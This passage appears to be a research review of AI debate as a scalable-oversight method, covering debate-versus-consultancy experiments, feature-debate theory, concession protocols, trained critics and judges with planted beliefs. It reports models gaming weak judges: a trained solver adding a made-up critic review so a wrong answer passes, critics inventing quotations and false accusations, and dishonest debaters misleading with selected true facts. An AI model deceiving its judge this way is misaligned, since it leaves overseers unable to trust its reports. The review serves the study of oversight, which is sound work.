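Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the debater and found no benefit from debate over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. It quoted less than half as much as people did and often repeated itself. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one.

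Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters within a few months. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and a model that couldn't see the story chose the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. Advisers had 300 words, so that judges in both conditions read about the same amount.

| What the judge had | People judging | AI model judging |
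|---|---|---|
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |

The 60% comes from a different set of questions, so the 28-point gain for people is approximate. An AI judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time.

Choosing more persuasive arguments made AI judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. The extra persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more in debates, as Irving and colleagues had hoped, but helped the wrong side more in consultancies, where there is no opponent.

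Khan and colleagues then varied what the debaters could write. An AI judge was most accurate when they could only quote, less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. As in the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, most of the benefit came from the quotations. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because people find them a more natural way to follow a dispute.

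They also read every debate that a human judge decided wrongly. In 67% of them, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations, often missing one that clearly proved the point. Better debaters could avoid this. In 26%, quotations couldn't easily show the correct answer, and in 14% the text only implied it. A debate could have more than one of these problems. When the text only implies the answer, the judge has to decide what the story means even if every quotation is genuine.

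### Training debaters to win

Choosing the best of 16 arguments doesn't change the model. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on debates against itself. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. At the end, an AI judge gave its confidence in the model's side. The model was then trained, without being told which answer was correct, to favor the speech that had led to higher confidence.

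The model's expected win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, although the training never rewarded accuracy. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before training. The same kind of training in consultancy didn't make the judge more accurate, and by the end 98% of the quoted material in the adviser's second speech had already appeared in its first.

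Arnesen and colleagues also tested how much of debate's advantage came from the debaters answering each other. They built two stronger versions of consultancy, in which the judge gets a case for each answer but neither adviser sees what the other wrote.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser's case for one answer | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately, with the results averaged | 72% |
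| A case for each answer, read side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Debate beat a single adviser by nine points, and seven of those came from reading both cases side by side. The replies account for at most the other two, and some of that may be because debaters and advisers were trained differently. Debates with one round, in which nobody could reply, were as accurate as debates with two.

This is a problem for the original argument for debate, which relied on each debater exposing the other's mistakes. But it may only mean that a small model was bad at exposing them. In one transcript, the debaters disagree about why a family is travelling through space. One quotes a plan to build a "good-sized community" as proof that they are missionaries, and the other quotes the grandfather's remark about "one hundred million dollars" as proof that they want money. Each then accuses the other of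 misinterpreting a genuine quotation, so the judge has little basis for choosing between them.

### What later work changed

The models in these experiments are now far behind the best available, but the design of the tests has changed more. Hiding the story made the judge's ignorance artificial, since an AI judge could have read it. Khan and colleagues also tried debates with nothing hidden, using GPT-4 as both debaters and judge on ten standard tests. Debate did worse on nine of them than the best method using a single model. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found little or no benefit from debate when nothing was hidden.

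In the 2026 mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge could read the whole problem, and nobody assigned the model an answer to defend. Adding a critic raised the model's best accuracy by only about two percentage points, but that accuracy then did not decline during further training.

The work on hidden stories remains relevant to records too long for a supervisor to read. Kenton and colleagues mention long documents and the logs of AI agents that write software. A debater could quote the log, and a program could check the quotation as it does for a story. Khan and colleagues left open whether their results would hold with much more evidence, where an honest debater could more easily miss the one relevant line.

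### When true facts mislead

A quotation check stops debaters from inventing evidence, but they can still choose which evidence to show. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies this problem with a simple model called feature debate. A world is a list of facts, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Both debaters know every fact. They state their answers, then take turns revealing one fact at a time until each has revealed *N*. They never lie about a fact, because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge could check it.

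The judge starts with accurate probabilities for every way the world could be. After each fact, she revises them using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The debater whose answer is closer to her final estimate wins.

The honest debater wins in this model if the answer depends on at most *N* facts, because either debater could reveal all of them without the other's help. If it depends on even one more, the result can be as wrong as possible. Suppose the answer is yes only if every item on a long list is true. The honest debater has to reveal the whole list, while the opponent only has to avoid mentioning it. A dishonest debater can also reveal a fact that looks damning until another fact explains it, so the honest debater has to use a turn to explain it.

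True facts can mislead even when they are independent pieces of evidence. For example, a judge deciding whether a captain stole some fuel starts with even odds. She has six relevant facts to consider. One, a fuel can in his cabin, is eight times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. The other five are each twice as likely if he is innocent. The judge can multiply these ratios because the facts are independent, meaning that none affects how strongly another counts. The result is odds of 32 to 8 that he is innocent, a probability of 80%.

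Each debater reveals their strongest facts first. After the fuel can, the captain's accuser has only irrelevant facts left.

| Facts each debater reveals | Odds of innocent to guilty | Probability he is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 4 to 8 | 33% |
| 3 | 8 to 8 | 50% |
| 4 | 16 to 8 | 67% |
| 5 | 32 to 8 | 80% |

When each side reveals one or two facts, the judge concludes that the captain is probably guilty, although every fact is true and she has weighed each one correctly. Her mistake, which Kovařík and Carey build into the model, is to treat the facts as if nobody had selected them. Their general guarantee would require six facts from each side, but five are enough here because the accuser reveals the sixth.

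Kovařík and Carey suggest a way to detect failing debates. If the result changes a lot depending on who speaks first, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. This test wouldn't help the captain, because the ratios multiply to the same product in any order.

Another of their results would help the judge decide when to stop listening. If debaters reveal their strongest evidence first, no fact a debater has left can be stronger than the last one they revealed, so the judge can work out how much the remaining turns could change her view. After one round, the captain's defender could still have four more facts as strong as the first, enough to reverse the verdict, so the judge should keep listening.

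More rounds didn't help the AI judges tested by Khan and colleagues, however. In debates of up to six rounds, the judges did best after one or two, and the weaker ones became less accurate after that. Part of the reason may be that some honest debaters chose poor quotations, since extra turns help only debaters who find the right evidence.

Feature debate also assumes that the judge already knows how strongly each fact supports each answer. The writers in the dispute about the alien ship disagreed about this. They accepted the same line from the story but argued about whether wanting unharmed captives pointed to bounty hunters. In the detective puzzles used by Liu and colleagues, presentation shifted verdicts even though both sides used the same agreed evidence.

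## Expert questions: disputes about facts the judge does not know

Suppose a time traveller tells a judge in the year 1800, "Today I played Fortnite," and an opponent who knows the modern world equally well denies it. The judge has never heard of electricity, screens or the internet, so nearly every premise in the debate is a matter of expert fact, even though nobody is hiding a text from the judge and either debater could explain what a video game is.

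This example is a weaker objection to debate than it seems. The judge can reach the right verdict without understanding electricity if she finds the time traveller's claims more plausible than the opponent's denials. The opponent also has to choose which claim to attack, and if he denies that a machine can show moving pictures, nobody needs to explain the internet. The time traveller can also point out holes in the opponent's story without teaching the judge modern physics.

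But a judge in 1800 will probably still get the last claim wrong if she decides early. "No machine can show moving pictures" probably sounds more plausible to her than the truth, and narrowing the debate to that claim hasn't given her anything to check it against.

### Judges who could see everything

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on nine sets of questions with two possible answers each. In three sets, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. The other six, in which nothing was hidden, covered school and college subjects, arithmetic problems, formal logic, common misconceptions, graduate-level science, and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and four models served as judges.

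When nothing was hidden, whether debate beat direct answering depended on the judge. These are the results for the five text-only sets.

| Judge | Ability compared with the debaters | Debate or direct answering? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Much weaker | Direct answering was better |
| GPT-3.5 | Weaker | Debate was better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Weaker | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same model | Direct answering was better |

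Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn much from the debates, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, which had no knowledge it lacked. The two judges of intermediate strength are closest to the situation debate is meant for, and they gained at most a little.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level problems in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer even with a search engine, appeared in two forms. In one, everyone saw only the question. In the other, the debaters also had an expert's explanation of the correct answer and could give the judge verified quotations from it. A premise about expert fact then becomes a premise about what the explanation says. On the three question sets where the debaters had a text hidden from the judge, including this second form of GPQA, debate beat direct answering for every judge except Gemma.

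Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that their strongest judge decided wrongly. Twelve were logic puzzles, in which the question states every premise, such as "Fae is a cat", and the judge only has to work out what follows. In 11 of the 12, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater correctly pointed out the flaw. So the judges in these experiments couldn't always be trusted to draw correct inferences either.

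The other 12 came from the set on common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater picked the reading that suited the wrong answer, much as the iceberg debater did with "the iceberg". Only one was impossible for the judge to decide without outside information. The 24 debates included none of the graduate-level science questions, so they don't show that disputes about unknown facts are rare.

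In all these debates, the experimenters assigned the answers. A real AI system would more often defend the answer it would choose itself, so Kenton and colleagues looked separately at the cases where the assigned answer matched the model's own choice. A single adviser that had chosen the wrong answer convinced the judge about as often as one that had chosen the right answer. When the adviser faced an opponent, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often but accepted right ones slightly less often.

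### When a critic is worth hearing

Elasky and colleagues tried to find out why an opponent would help one weak judge and not another. They used programming problems and the visual logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of it, the critic, was free to agree or disagree and explained why. A weaker model from the same family then judged whether the solution was correct.

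They scored judges on identifying both correct and incorrect solutions, so that a judge who approved everything would do badly. They also reviewed sampled transcripts to see how often a judge who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem for itself.

| Strong model and judge | Change in score with a critic, in points | Judge did its own check: without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|
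| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the disagreement without checking who was right. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right from wrong solutions and the judge verifies what the critic says. In all five pairs, a model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

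Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters. Five pairs is also a small sample to base a rule on, and models from one family may overlook the same mistakes. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about this research by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes the failing judges as below a threshold of ability and reports that the stronger pairs also improved on mathematics.

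They also replaced the judge in the first pair with the same model as the critic. The benefit of adding a critic fell from 14 points to about three, because the new judge was much better than the old one at judging solutions without a critic but no better at judging debates. A critic therefore helps most when it knows something the judge doesn't, provided the judge can check the critic's point once told.

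That combination is common in programming. The judge may not be able to tell whether a program is correct, but a critic can name an input on which it fails, and the judge can trace what happens to that input. On the logic puzzles, the critic can point to a square of the grid that breaks the proposed rule. In both cases, the judge can check a short calculation instead of having to assess a premise that requires expertise. After one such message, further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, perhaps because a judge who has confirmed a counterexample has little left to learn.

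### Letting the experts concede

Many expert questions have no counterexample that a layperson could test. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that weak judges should decide less in these cases. Its method drops the rule that each side must keep defending its answer, and lets two AI consultants try to settle the question between themselves. The idea comes from mediation and from techniques for finding the crux of a disagreement.

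1. Each consultant answers the question independently and gives its reasoning.
2. If the answers differ, each reads the other's reasoning and lists every point of conflict, such as a disputed premise or a step that doesn't follow.
3. For each conflict, it says whose argument is stronger.
4. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other consultant's, and says how confident it is.
5. They repeat this for up to five turns, stopping if they agree.
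6. The judge reads their final positions and gives an answer, which may differ from theirs.

In one example, the consultants had to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and choose the intermediate result from a list. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6, although its calculation, 3 × 7 + 3, never produced a 6. After reading each other's reasoning, they swapped answers, then swapped back. On the third turn, GPT-4o adopted 3/7 and Claude kept it, pointing out that 3 × 7 + 3 used only three of the four numbers.

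That was the crux, and the judge could settle it by reading the question. An ordinary debate about the same puzzle also exposed the missing seven, so this example isn't evidence that conceding works better than debating. Jiang and colleagues ran most of their tests on GPQA and two other collections of expert-level questions, where the crux was more likely to be something the judge didn't know.

### How much the judge matters

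Jiang and colleagues derive a formula for the accuracy of this method. Let *T* be the share of discussions that end with both consultants agreeing on the true answer, *D* the share that end with them still disagreeing, and *q* the probability that the judge picks the right side in those. Leaving out the rare cases in which the judge rejects what the consultants offer,

accuracy ≈ *T* + *D* × *q*.

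Discussions that end in agreement on a wrong answer add nothing.

Suppose the consultants discuss 100 questions. They agree on the right answer to 60, agree on a wrong answer to 36, and remain divided on four. A judge who tosses a coin gets two of those four right, so the accuracy is 0.60 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 62%. A judge who always picks the right side gets all four, and the accuracy is 64%. In a debate, neither side is allowed to concede, so *T* = 0, *D* = 1, and the accuracy is *q*, which is 50% for the coin-tossing judge and 100% for the perfect one.

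The example is close to what happened in the experiment. The consultants were either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, or GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, and they still disagreed at the end of only 12 of 619 discussions. When they agreed, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer 605 of 607 times, although the judge's overall accuracy implies that more than 200 of the agreed answers were wrong. The judge had instructions to look for logical coherence and avoid relying on knowledge of the subject, so two consultants who share a false premise can easily pass its test.

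| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads each consultant's independent case | 57.0% |
| Consultants may concede | 62.1% |
| Always accept the stronger consultant's first answer | 64.6% |

Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which exactly one consultant was right at the start. Choosing a consultant at random would therefore have been right half the time, and judges who read debates did no better. Letting the consultants concede raised accuracy by 12.9 points, but accuracy was still slightly lower than if the judges had ignored the discussion and trusted whichever model was usually better.

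An overseer might not know which model is stronger. To check that the method wasn't just deferring to the stronger consultant, Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on questions that each consultant got right about half the time. Across their 12 combinations of consultants, judges and question sets, the average score was about 59% when consultants could concede and 42% for debate. Trusting either consultant would have scored about 50%, so the discussions that allowed concessions improved on that.

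The gains varied across the three collections. GPT-4o and Claude reached the right answer in fewer than 40% of the disputes from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three, even in the balanced test. On those questions, discussion more often led the consultant with the right answer to give way.

The advantage over debate also depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, letting them concede raised accuracy by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lowered it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for two stronger groups. This is because a better judge raises *q* in the formula, and *q* affects every question in a debate but only the few unresolved ones when the consultants can concede. An overseer who can follow the arguments therefore makes less use of that ability by asking the experts to agree first.

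### If the experts are wrong or dishonest

The selection of questions matters for real use because an overseer can see that two consultants disagree, but not whether one of them is right. If both were wrong in a fifth of disputes, they could never reach the truth in those cases, since each may only keep their own answer or adopt the other's. The 62.1% would then fall to about 50%, and debate would likewise fall to about 39%. Neither method starts when both experts first give the same wrong answer.

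Jiang and colleagues also assume that the consultants reason honestly. They say debate and their own method are similarly vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest. Their method seems more vulnerable than debate, because debate gives an honest opponent a reason to keep attacking a false claim, while a consultant who may concede can be talked out of the truth. GPT-4o changed its answer on 86% of its turns. A dishonest partner that refused to change its answer would probably have persuaded it in many of those discussions, and the judge would have seen two experts in agreement.

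Their proof that conceding beats debate for weak judges requires the consultants' stated confidence to be accurate too. They measure its error as the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so zero is perfect. The lower bound in the proof is above 50% only if this error is below 0.0625. The lowest error they measured for any model and type of move was 0.068, and it was usually between 0.4 and 0.55 when a consultant ended a turn with the wrong answer. The consultants were often confident when wrong, so their confidence would have given the judge little warning.

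None of this shows what would happen if developers trained consultants to win the judge's approval. In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and objects only to serious errors, but rewarded it when the judge ruled against the solver. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. A critic told to present the strongest case against the solution learned the same behaviour. An instruction to cooperate may therefore lose its effect if training rewards winning.

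### Training against a judge who knows less

The solver and critic in that experiment were copies of one Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On its own, the judge could solve about 67% of the test problems, which resembled those in a mathematics competition for strong school students. The trained solver soon did better than the judge, so the judge was judging solutions it often couldn't have produced.

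| Training method | Best accuracy of the solver |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Rewards come from an answer key, with no AI judge | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the ordinary judge and the answer key. Accuracy then held steady with a critic and declined without one. Kenton and colleagues consider this second result more important, because developers in a field with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

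One solution from the training without a critic shows how a false premise could get through. During the day, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a pile, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters? The solver reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either finished or still waiting, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. This falsely assumes that letter 9 always comes first after lunch.

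But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. If *k* of the first seven letters are waiting, letter 9 can take any of *k* + 1 places in the order or be missing from it. Adding up the possibilities gives 704. But the solver had answered 128 and added a made-up review in which the critic found no flaws, and the judge accepted the answer. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solver's answers imitated the judge or critic in some way.

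A judge needs no expertise to see this mistake once somebody points it out. A critic could mention one missing order, such as letter 7 followed by letter 9, and the judge could check it against the puzzle. The trained critics often pointed to steps the solver had skipped or claims it had not justified. They also complained about supposed ambiguities in the wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but these complaints rarely won a majority of the judge's votes.

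Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The critic now invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. Replies made no difference in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, but nobody had trained those critics to exploit a judge.

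A similar experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), which also trained models to debate mathematics before a weaker judge, had a less encouraging result. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections as training went on. They point out that the starting model could already solve most of the easier problems, and think this led the researchers to limit how long it could reason. Kenton and colleagues' own critics also dominated the game until they imposed a word limit, so the difference in results may be due as much to the rules as to the difficulty of the problems.

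In another test, Kenton and colleagues kept the solver fixed and used the answer key to train only the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to give useful feedback, or it may have changed its verdict too rarely. Either way, being able to recognize a right answer didn't readily make the model able to convince a less capable judge.

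### Which facts may a solver assume?

A mathematical solution can't prove everything from scratch. The solver might cite a theorem that the judge has never heard of and that might not exist. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, neither the judge nor the debaters could look up such a theorem, so the researchers gave the judge a rule about which premises to allow.

The solver may use standard definitions and well-known facts from a typical undergraduate mathematics degree without proving them. If it relies on an advanced result, such as a theorem in a paper or the solution to a competition problem, it must include a complete proof, or the judge must mark the solution incorrect. The judge decides what counts as standard or advanced, and the instructions include a warning that the solver might present invented results as facts.

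Under this rule, the solver can't win by relying on an expert fact that the judge can't check. It has to derive the result from premises the judge is already supposed to know, so the dispute is about whether each step follows. The rule also puts the burden of proof on the solver. The critic doesn't have to show that a cited theorem is false, which would be hard if the theorem were obscure or made up.

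But it will reject some right answers. A solver who correctly applies a real advanced theorem without proving it should lose, even though the judge is also instructed to base the verdict on whether the final answer is correct. Deciding whether a theorem is standard also takes some knowledge of mathematics. A weak judge might reject a familiar result under an unfamiliar name, or accept an invented one that sounds elementary.

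Kenton and colleagues gave the judge the same rule with and without a critic, so their results don't show how much the rule helped. The rule would also be hard to use outside mathematics. A pharmacist can't prove from undergraduate chemistry that an old man's new tablets will slow his reactions. She would have to cite a trial, and under a rule like this one she would lose. For her evidence to count, the judge would have to be able to look up the trial and have some reason to trust the people who ran it.

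## COVID-19, climate and unfamiliar science: judges who start from false beliefs

A pharmacist in a debate can cite a drug trial, but the judge may already believe that drug companies fake their trials. Debates about an unfamiliar short story avoid this problem, because the judge has no prior opinion about the story. Most people do have opinions about vaccines or the climate, and belief bias could lead them to side with whichever debater agrees with them.

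Two experiments recruited judges who already had opinions on the topic. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose people with opposing views about COVID-19 and asked them to judge specific claims about it. Carro and colleagues used ten scientific topics that few people follow, and recorded whether each judge's initial belief was true or false. In both experiments, the disputes were mostly about factual premises that require expert knowledge.

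### Believers and sceptics on COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues took 121 claims from a collection whose makers had checked each one against scientific papers. The origin of the virus, which experts still dispute, is a harder question because there is no established answer to check against. The researchers surveyed 650 people and picked 68 as judges, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones.

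Each session had three steps.

1. The judge read a claim, said whether it was true or false, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100.
2. In a debate, two copies of the AI model GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds, and the judge could question either of them. In consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned answer.
3. The judge answered again, with a new confidence and a written reason.

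In both protocols, the AI systems could cite reference sources relevant to the claim. Each protocol had 448 sessions, and sessions averaged about 11 minutes. These are the percentages of correct answers before and after.

| Judges | Debate: before | After | Consultancy: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
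| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The abstract reports that debate helped mainstream judges most, with an improvement of 15.2%. This is the difference between their final accuracy with debate (71.1%) and with a single adviser (55.9%). Compared with their starting accuracy, debate improved mainstream judges by 6.9 points and sceptics by 7.0. The gap between the two protocols was larger for mainstream judges because the single adviser made them less accurate but made sceptics more accurate.

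For sceptics, debate was 4.7 points ahead of consultancy. If the two protocols were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in five. Rahman and colleagues also tested whether debate's advantage differed between the two groups and found no statistically significant difference. The 448 sessions of each kind came from only 68 people, so they are weaker evidence than sessions with 448 separate judges would be.

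Sceptics began only two to four points less accurate than mainstream judges. The small gap is unsurprising, because a person's general view of the pandemic often doesn't lead them to the right or wrong answer on a specific claim. Someone who trusts masks, for example, may wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. The experiment tested people with opposing outlooks who were wrong about similar numbers of claims, so it is weaker evidence about how debate affects someone whose outlook leads them to the wrong answer.

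### How advisers talked people out of right answers

Mainstream judges changed a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of both debates and consultancies. Sceptics showed no significant difference between the protocols in either direction.

The damage came from advisers who were wrong. When a wrong adviser contradicted a judge who had started with the right answer, about half of the judges gave up that answer (60% of mainstream judges and 39% of sceptics). Sceptics weren't just more stubborn, since they were nearly as willing as mainstream judges to switch when the adviser was right. However, each comparison rests on 40 to 76 sessions per group.

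Judges seem to have resisted their advisers too little, although Rahman and colleagues suggest that an adviser who disagrees with a judge often triggers resistance. Three-quarters of the judges who were wrong switched when an adviser who was right contradicted them. Across all consultancies, judges ended up agreeing with 84% of the advisers who were right and 63% of those who were wrong. In a debate, a false case that persuasive would at least face an opponent with its own sources.

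### Climate claims

In the version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, people also judged claims about climate change. In the first version, only AI judges had assessed those claims. Debate again did better than consultancy, by 4% to 10% across the two subjects according to the abstract. The COVID-19 gap was about 10 points, so the climate gap was probably smaller.

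A smaller gap between debate and consultancy wouldn't by itself mean that debate was less useful for climate claims, because the gap also depends on how well people judge with a single adviser. On COVID-19, debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points, but accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy for one group and 4.7 points higher for the other.

### Ten topics that few people follow

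Carro and colleagues wanted topics on which people would have some belief but not a strong one. They avoided politically divisive questions because many have no agreed answer. Some of the same researchers had earlier run debates on subjective questions, where they measured how persuasive the debaters were rather than how accurate the judges were.

Their topics included supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs, quantum computers and images of black holes. For each topic, they wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten pairs of specific statements to match. For nuclear fusion, the general question is whether anyone has produced a controlled fusion reaction on Earth. In one pair, the true statement is that a laboratory called the Joint European Torus released a record 59 megajoules of fusion energy, and the false one is that it never sustained fusion.

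A person who doubts that controlled fusion exists will probably choose the false specific statement. The researchers designed the pairs this way to link the general belief to the specific answer, a link that was weak in the COVID-19 experiment. In each condition, about half of the judges held the true general belief.

Some of the specific statements are premises about what is on record. One concerns whether McKinsey, a consulting firm, expects 2,000 to 5,000 working quantum computers by 2030 or only the first one. Anyone could settle this by looking up McKinsey's estimate, but the debaters had no document to quote from. The researchers took the true statements from reliable sources, but no specialists in these fields checked the pairs.

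Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two specific statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Each copy also had to stay consistent with the matching general statement. The researchers feared that a model trained to be truthful would otherwise defend the false side by restating the true one in different words. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could carry over lessons from an earlier one.

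Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant increase. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, even though judges became more confident.

The percentages match 92 people in the debate condition, with 38 right at first and 53 at the end, and 80 people in consultancy. With groups this small, the starting points matter, and the debate group started unusually low compared with the 48.5% accuracy across all conditions. If all 92 had chosen their final answers by tossing a coin, accuracy would have risen to about 50%, producing more than half of the improvement.

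The final score of 57.6%, or 53 right answers out of 92, isn't far above chance either. Its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes 50%. The debate group finished about nine points ahead of the consultancy group, but if the protocols worked equally well, a gap at least that large would still occur about a quarter of the time. The experiment is reasonable evidence that debate moved people towards the truth, but weaker evidence that debate works better than a single adviser. The COVID-19 experiment is better evidence for the second claim because it had far more sessions.

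### Does a correction spread to related claims?

A judge might learn from a debate that one statement is false but keep the belief behind it. To test this, Carro and colleagues gave another group a debate about one claim and then asked them about a different claim on the same topic.

Suppose a judge believes that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. She reads a debate about American policy in the 1970s. One side says the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the other says it paid for exploratory research and then gave up. Afterwards, she has to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. The debate never mentioned the crash, but if it convinced her that there were supersonic passenger flights to ban, "commercial flight" becomes the more likely answer.

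The group was right 50.6% of the time on the first claim and 58.4% on the second. The second figure is almost the same as in the ordinary debate condition, which the researchers take as a sign that the benefit carried over.

This is weak evidence. The 58.4% wasn't significantly better than guessing, and the two percentages come from different questions, so part of the change could be due to a difference in difficulty. The confidence interval for the difference between the two debate conditions runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. Judges in the ordinary condition beat guessing by less than eight points, so the result is compatible with both full transfer and no transfer.

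### AI judges with a borrowed personality

Both teams repeated their experiments with AI models as judges. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas, each matching one of their human judges in age, gender, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19.

| Judge of the COVID-19 debates | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, without a persona | 70.7% |
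| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters couldn't see | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters could see | 78.5% |

Accuracy didn't fall when the debaters could see the judge's persona, even though this could have helped the dishonest one exploit the judge's prejudices. Rahman and colleagues conclude that judges with personas might help supervise advanced AI systems.

The personas improved GPT-4o's accuracy but didn't make it judge debates more like the people it was imitating. It gave the same verdict as the matching person in 66.1% of debates with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges who are right 70.1% and 78.5% of the time would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated, since both are usually right. So these judges can't replace sceptical or mainstream people in a test of whether debate overcomes human bias. It is also unclear why giving a model a layperson's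 beliefs about vaccines and masks would make it better at judging claims about COVID-19.

### Instructing a model to be wrong

Most of the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested already knew many of the answers. Before reading a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 92.9%. Debate didn't help them consistently. Gemini rose to 96.0% and Claude fell to 78.9%, though neither change was significant. The small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than a coin toss.

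The researchers then tried to give the models false beliefs. They wrote a general belief about the topic into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. For every debate, one copy of the judge received the true belief and another received the false one, so overall accuracy began near 50%.

| Judge | False belief: before debate | After | All copies: before debate | After |
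|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% | 52.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% | 50.3% | 60.1% |

After the debate, Claude's copies with the false belief became less accurate, while those with the true belief became slightly more accurate, from 91.4% to 93.4%. The overall figures for Claude don't show this split. Each group had read a strong case for both sides and moved further towards its starting belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most easily corrected of the models tested, but its copies with the false belief still chose the wrong statement about four times out of five.

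Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude. Copies with the false belief improved from 11% to 21%, and copies with the true belief fell from 92% to 75%. A single adviser seems to have pulled judges towards the side it argued for, while a debate gave them arguments to defend the beliefs in their instructions.

A person reading the same debates might behave differently. Someone who thinks that nobody has ever captured an image of a black hole doesn't already know the right answer, so the debate can tell them about the telescope and the image. Claude chose the true statement 85% of the time when nobody told it what to believe. It didn't lose that knowledge when the researchers added a false belief to its instructions, so the debate mostly told it things it already had access to. Its willingness to keep playing the part had to change. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate helps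 most when it supplies missing information.

The model also had two conflicting instructions: to answer authentically from the assigned point of view, and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model may have kept the false belief because it gave more weight to the first instruction, so the large gap between Claude and Gemini could reflect how they weigh the two instructions more than how open they are to evidence.

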